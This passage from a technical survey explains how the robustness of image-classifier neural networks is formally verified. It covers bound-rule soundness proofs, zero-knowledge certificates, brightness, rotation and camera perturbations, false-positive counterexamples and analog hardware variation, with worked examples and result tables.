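Bound-based certifiers depend on rules such as the affine ReLU rule, and researchers usually prove these by hand. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (2025) hands this work to a computer. To see why that is feasible, take the upper line of the ReLU rule. It is sound if no numbers l, u and h satisfy all of the following:

- l < 0 < u
- l ≤ h ≤ u
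- (u − l)·ReLU(h) > u·(h − l)

If h is negative, the last line becomes 0 > u·(h − l), which is impossible because neither factor is negative. If h is zero or positive, the line simplifies to h > u, which contradicts the second line. An SMT solver for polynomial arithmetic can work through cases like these. The formula has only three unknowns, and the result holds for every unstable ReLU in every network, whereas a Marabou proof covers one region of one network.

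A correct rule can still have a faulty implementation. Zhou and colleagues, for example, found bugs in established verifiers. Proving the code correct closes this gap, which is close to impossible for a mature verifier with many optimisations, but a Lipschitz certifier is small enough for such a proof. Tobler and colleagues used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in system for checking proofs about code, to write the certifier that Murray attacked.

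The formally proved certifier was slow because it used exact fractions. Calculating how far each weight matrix can stretch a list of numbers took it tens of hours for the CIFAR-10 network. Murray's version does this in 19.5 seconds in double precision, with a proof that the tracked rounding error never makes the result too small. His theory also accounts for rounding in the network itself. He checked the theory in the theorem prover Rocq, but the certifier he ran is a separate Python program without a proof. The slower certifier ignores the network's rounding, so neither certifier yet has proved code that accounts for it.

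### Proofs that keep the network secret

The methods so far require the person checking a certificate to see the network's weights. A company may want to keep the weights secret, and if they could reveal patient data, a hospital may have to. A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method for convincing somebody that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The owner first publishes a commitment, a short code that hides the weights but prevents the owner from swapping them later, and then proves that the network behind the commitment is robust around a given input.

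*Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum et al., 2026) does this with CROWN's upper and lower lines. Cryptographic proofs make every calculation much slower, so its system, PANDA, searches for good lines outside the proof and proves only that the chosen lines enclose the activation function. This takes four simple inequalities per neuron. For a network with more than 2.9 million parameters, the owner takes five minutes to produce a proof and the user takes ten seconds to check it.

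Rounding is a bigger problem in zero-knowledge proofs than in ordinary verification. The proofs use whole numbers in a finite range, so they have to approximate fractions and lose more precision in each step. According to *Azkaban* (September 2026), earlier protocols overlooked how this rounding affects soundness. The Azkaban system uses interval arithmetic designed to stay sound under the rounding, with special methods for division and for long sums of products. It handles fully connected and convolutional networks. For certificates of individual fairness, which state that a network treats similar people alike, it produces proofs up to a hundred times as fast as the best earlier protocol.

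A user of either system learns that the committed weights have the property, but still needs evidence that the network answering the queries uses those weights. Other zero-knowledge systems can provide that evidence by proving that a particular answer came from a committed network.

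## Does a certified radius cover the disturbances that occur in practice?

A certificate at radius ε covers every combination of independent pixel changes up to ε, including many that a camera would almost never produce. It doesn't cover a slight rotation or a change of lighting that changes any pixel's value by more than ε. Verifiers can also check regions that match a particular disturbance, and affine arithmetic suits some of these regions well.

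### Too wide and too narrow at once

*Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) points out that any certificate requires someone to define a "small" change. The usual choice is the L-infinity box, because it gives each input its own interval and the standard tools accept intervals directly.

The box of allowed pixel changes includes the worst possible pattern, which random sensor noise almost never produces. A proof can therefore fail because of an image that the camera is very unlikely to capture.

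Ordinary disturbances often fall outside the certified box. A cloud that darkens a photograph by 20 grey levels takes it far beyond a radius of 2/255. Rotating an MNIST digit by five degrees moves a point that is 12 pixels from the centre by about one pixel. At the edge of a pen stroke, that can turn a white pixel black, so ε would have to be close to 1 to include the rotated image, and no useful classifier is robust at that radius. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel et al., 2026) also argues against enlarging the box, because a box that contained the transformed images would ignore the constraints that tie their pixels together, and the resulting bounds would be too loose to prove anything.

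### Brightness as one shared noise symbol

A brightness shift adds the same amount to every pixel. In affine arithmetic, each pixel becomes its original value plus b·e1, where b is the largest shift and e1 is a noise symbol shared by all pixels. A 784-pixel image then needs one noise symbol instead of 784. Albarghouthi gives a two-dimensional example in which both coordinates equal 2 + e1. The points form a line from (1, 1) to (3, 3), whereas independent changes would fill the square between those corners.

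For the small network at (1, 0), a brightness shift of at most b gives x1 = 1 + b·e1 and x2 = b·e1, so h1 = 1 + 2b·e1 and h2 = 1. The second neuron no longer varies, and the margin is a1 + 0.5. Since a1 is never negative, the margin is always at least 0.5, and no brightness shift of any size can change the answer.

| Method | Provable radius, independent changes | Provable brightness shift |
|---|---|---|
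| Interval arithmetic | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Affine forms | 0.683 | 0.809 |
| Exact | 0.75 | No limit |

Interval arithmetic does not improve, because it cannot represent that x1 and x2 move together. Affine forms are limited only because the ReLU rule allows a1 to be negative. Running intervals alongside them, as PyRAT does, removes this limit.

Contrast changes are just as simple for a fixed image. They multiply each pixel's distance from a mean value by a factor c, so the new pixel value is linear in c. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) models brightness and contrast together by replacing each pixel value p with ψ·p + φ, so two noise symbols are enough. If the pixels also have independent noise, p is unknown too, and the product ψ·p is no longer linear.

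An SMT solver can use the same idea. In *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing*, Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues (2024) added one input neuron for brightness to an Airbus prototype network and connected it to every pixel with weight 1. The network has about 8,000 ReLUs and sorts 32-by-32-pixel images into aircraft, vehicles, people and empty scenes. They then used the SMT solver Marabou to check brightness shifts and independent noise, and the analysis finished in time for 1,097 correctly classified images.

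With changes of up to 0.1, or about 25 grey levels, Marabou proved 1,073 images robust to brightness shifts but only 14 robust to independent noise. It found noise counterexamples for 829 images and left 254 undecided. Even at a brightness shift of 0.5, it proved 958 images robust, but the encoding lets pixel values go below 0 or above 1. A real camera would clip them at these limits, and the proof does not cover the clipped image. A verifier can include clipping by passing each shifted value t through ReLU(t) − ReLU(t − 1).

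### Medical images

In *Verification of Medical Image Classifiers under Clinically Aligned Perturbations*, DiSanto and Khodapanah Aghdam ran Marabou and α,β-CROWN on two sets of 28-by-28-pixel medical images. PneumoniaMNIST contains chest X-rays in two classes, and DermaMNIST contains skin images in seven. For each set, they trained a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 128 neurons and a small convolutional network, both without robustness training. Accuracy was about 83 per cent on the X-rays and 69 to 71 per cent on the skin images.

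The experiments covered L-infinity boxes with ε between 1/255 and 5/255, and brightness shifts of up to 5/255 and 10/255. Each row of the table combines 80 runs (20 images × two disturbance sizes × two verifiers).

| Network | Disturbance | Robust | Counterexample | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays, fully connected | Box | 74 | 6 | 0 |
| X-rays, fully connected | Brightness | 64 | 16 | 0 |
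| X-rays, convolutional | Box | 78 | 1 | 1 |
| X-rays, convolutional | Brightness | 37 | 23 | 20 |
| Skin, fully connected | Box | 72 | 8 | 0 |
| Skin, fully connected | Brightness | 59 | 20 | 1 |
| Skin, convolutional | Box | 24 | 24 | 32 |
| Skin, convolutional | Brightness | 8 | 47 | 25 |

Most of the brightness shifts that DiSanto and Khodapanah Aghdam tested were larger than the boxes they were compared with, so the comparison does not support their conclusion that brightness shifts expose more severe failures than independent noise. Every brightness shift of up to 5/255 lies inside the box with ε = 5/255, so any counterexample to the shift is also a counterexample to the box. At equal sizes, the brightness test is therefore never harder to pass than the box test, and for the Airbus network it was easier. The study does show that these networks can fail under lighting changes of 10 grey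 levels or less, which a certificate at 1/255 or 3/255 would not reveal.

The two verifiers never contradicted each other. Of the 320 problems, Marabou left 71 undecided after its limit of 120 seconds, and α,β-CROWN resolved 68 of them. It found counterexamples for 62 and proved robustness for only six, so its advantage here lay mostly in finding counterexamples. (The paper's comparison of the tools gives slightly different totals from its results by network, with 160 counterexamples instead of 145, so small differences in the table mean little.)

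### Rotation and camera movement

A rotation also has a single unknown, the angle, but a pixel's value can rise and fall several times as the angle grows. To compute that value, the program traces the pixel back to its position in the original image, which usually falls between pixels, and takes a weighted average of the four nearest values.

DeepG, a verifier from 2019, encloses this curve between two straight lines. It finds the lower line as follows:

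1. Compute the pixel's value at a sample of angles and fit a line that lies on or below all of them.
2. Bound how fast the gap between the curve and the line can change with the angle.
3. Lower the line by the furthest the curve could dip below it between samples.

If the samples are 0.1 degrees apart, every angle is within 0.05 degrees of a sample. If the gap between the curve and the line also changes by at most 0.2 per degree, the curve can dip at most 0.01 below the line. The lines for all pixels depend on the same angle, so a verifier can still cancel part of the angle's effect in later layers.

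*Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (Batten, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) uses two lines on each side, which follow a bend in the curve more closely. For rotations of up to 10 degrees on a convolutional MNIST network, this raised the share of images proved robust from 20 to 48 per cent.

Slow computation was the main obstacle until *Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) reformulated DeepG's calculations for graphics processors. The resulting tool certified 98 of 100 MNIST images for rotations of up to 30 degrees either way, and the network had misclassified the other two. It took 0.4 seconds per image, compared with 211 seconds for DeepG. It also certified 65 per cent of CIFAR-10 images for rotations of up to 10 degrees, and 18 per cent of TinyImageNet images for rotations of up to five degrees.

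These proofs divide the range of angles into small parts, and the proof for an image succeeds only if it succeeds for every part. *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* (2021) divided rotations of up to 40 degrees either way into 200 parts and verified 82.1 per cent of the parts, but only 15 per cent of the images.

Moving the camera also changes the perspective. Durand and colleagues derive exact formulas for the new pixel values when the scene is flat, like a road sign or a runway, and nothing blocks the view. They applied the method to a pilot-assistance network that detects whether the runway is visible. The method certified 16 per cent of test images for camera shifts of 10 centimetres and 1 per cent for rotations of one degree. The network had no robustness training, and it may still be robust on some of the uncertified images.

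### Counterexamples that an expert would accept

Local robustness requires a network to keep its original answer even when the altered image looks like another class. For example, the verifier α,β-CROWN reported a counterexample in which a network classified an altered 0 as a 6, but the altered digit did look like a 6. *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks* (Afzal, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) calls such counterexamples false positives and measures how common they are.

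Asking experts to label thousands of images was impractical, so other classifiers labeled them instead, nine for MNIST and 13 for CIFAR-10. A class counted as acceptable if at least three of the nine, or four of the 13, predicted it, so an image could have more than one acceptable class. If no class had enough votes, the threshold was lowered.

For one MNIST network at ε = 0.03, α,β-CROWN found 695 counterexamples, and the group of classifiers accepted the network's answer on 48 of them, or 6.9 per cent. For one CIFAR-10 network at the same radius, the group accepted 12 of 615, or 1.95 per cent. Afzal and colleagues then checked these verdicts by hand. On MNIST, they judged 13 of the 48 to be real errors and found 44 false positives that the group had missed. This makes 79 false positives, or 11.4 per cent, although the paper reports 12.86 per cent. The group was therefore a poor substitute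 for a person, and it understated the number of false positives on MNIST.

Afzal and colleagues also relaxed the property to allow any class the group accepted for the original image. On the MNIST network, the share of false positives fell to 3.2 per cent, but the number of images proved robust rose only from 294 to 307. For most of the images with a disputable counterexample, the verifier found another that a person would also consider misclassified. On this network, the strict definition of robustness therefore leads to only a slight overestimate of the number of fragile images.

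### Uncertainty in the hardware

Disturbances can also arise inside the machine that runs the network. An analog neural network represents numbers as electric currents, which saves energy, but no two transistors are exactly alike. Engineers usually test the effect of these differences by Monte Carlo simulation, in which they simulate the circuit many times with random variations.

Abu-Haeyeh and colleagues replaced these simulations with bounds in their 2025 study of device mismatch. Their model keeps the input fixed and multiplies each neuron's value by 1 + α·e in the first layer and 1 + β·e in later ones, with a separate noise symbol e for every neuron. Suppose α and β are both 0.1 in the small network at input (1, 0). Then h1 and h2 each range over [0.9, 1.1]. Before the output layer's own errors are included, y1 is at most 2.6 and y2 at most 1.1, so those errors are at most 0.26 and 0.11.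 The margin is at least 1.5 − 0.1 − 0.1 − 0.26 − 0.11 = 0.93, so errors of this size cannot change the network's answer.

They tested zonotopes and affine arithmetic decision diagrams, which split at each ReLU, on two small networks. The Iris network sorts flowers into three species from four measurements and has eight hidden neurons. The MNIST network has ten hidden neurons and takes images reduced to 14 by 14 pixels. The last two columns give the share of simulated outputs that fell inside the bounds when the model allowed for variations of one or three standard deviations.

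| Data | Method | Time | Enclosed, one deviation | Enclosed, three deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | Simulation | 7,935 s | | |
| Iris | Zonotopes | 0.265 s | 88.66% | 99.99% |
| Iris | Decision diagrams | 0.181 s | 87.83% | 99.78% |
| MNIST | Simulation | 162,815 s | | |
| MNIST | Zonotopes | 0.763 s | 93.71% | 99.99% |
| MNIST | Decision diagrams | 0.444 s | 93.69% | 99.94% |

The MNIST simulations took about 45 hours. Computing the bounds also takes simulation, but only 75 seconds on a circuit of two neurons, and the results can be reused for other networks of the same type. The decision diagrams enclose slightly fewer simulations than zonotopes do because their bounds are tighter. With these tighter bounds, they also verified 63 of the 75 Iris inputs, compared with 59 for zonotopes.

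The guarantee holds only for α and β within the chosen ranges, which come from standard deviations fitted to simulations. If a transistor deviates by more than that, the proof does not cover the chip. The 99.99 per cent figure is evidence that the ranges are realistic, but its reliability depends on how well the simulator matches the factory.

Variations in manufacturing can also shift many transistors in the same direction. *Formally Verifying Analog Neural Networks Under Process Variations Using Polynomial Zonotopes* (Abu-Haeyeh, Ladner and colleagues, 2026) describes these shifts mainly with two parameters shared by the whole circuit. The weights depend on these parameters through cubic polynomials. Polynomial zonotopes verified one Iris example that plain zonotopes were too loose to verify. On the MNIST network, accuracy was 87 per cent without variations, and the share of images verified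 as correct was 78 per cent at one standard deviation, 71 at two and 59 at three.

### Inputs that nobody has tested

A new photograph falls inside a certified box only if every pixel lies within ε of the same pixel in a test image, which almost never happens. We can therefore infer little about any particular new image from the certificates for test images. But we can estimate what proportion of new images from the same source the verifier would certify. If it certifies 60 per cent of 1,000 randomly chosen test images, it should certify between about 57 and 63 per cent of new ones. This estimate may not hold for images from a different camera or hospital.

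The alternative is to certify each new input when it arrives. A Lipschitz certificate is more practical here because searching for a proof can take minutes. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) proved the correctness of such a certifier, which checks each output as the network produces it.

Such a certificate shows that the answer is stable, but nobody has yet confirmed that the answer is correct. The input may also have been altered before it reached the network. If an adversary moves the small network's input from (1, 0) to (1, −2), the network outputs class 2, and a verifier can certify that wrong answer at a radius of 0.5. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) warn in *Position* that users may expect more from a "guaranteed" result than it provides, and they consider this a security risk in itself.

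Some researchers aim for global robustness, which covers a whole input region rather than the surroundings of one known input. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) applies zonotopes to this problem and includes an example covering all inputs whose two coordinates lie between 0 and 1. No useful classifier can keep its answer unchanged within a fixed radius of every input, because inputs on opposite sides of a class boundary can be arbitrarily close together. A global guarantee must therefore make an exception for inputs near a boundary, such as letting the system decline to answer.
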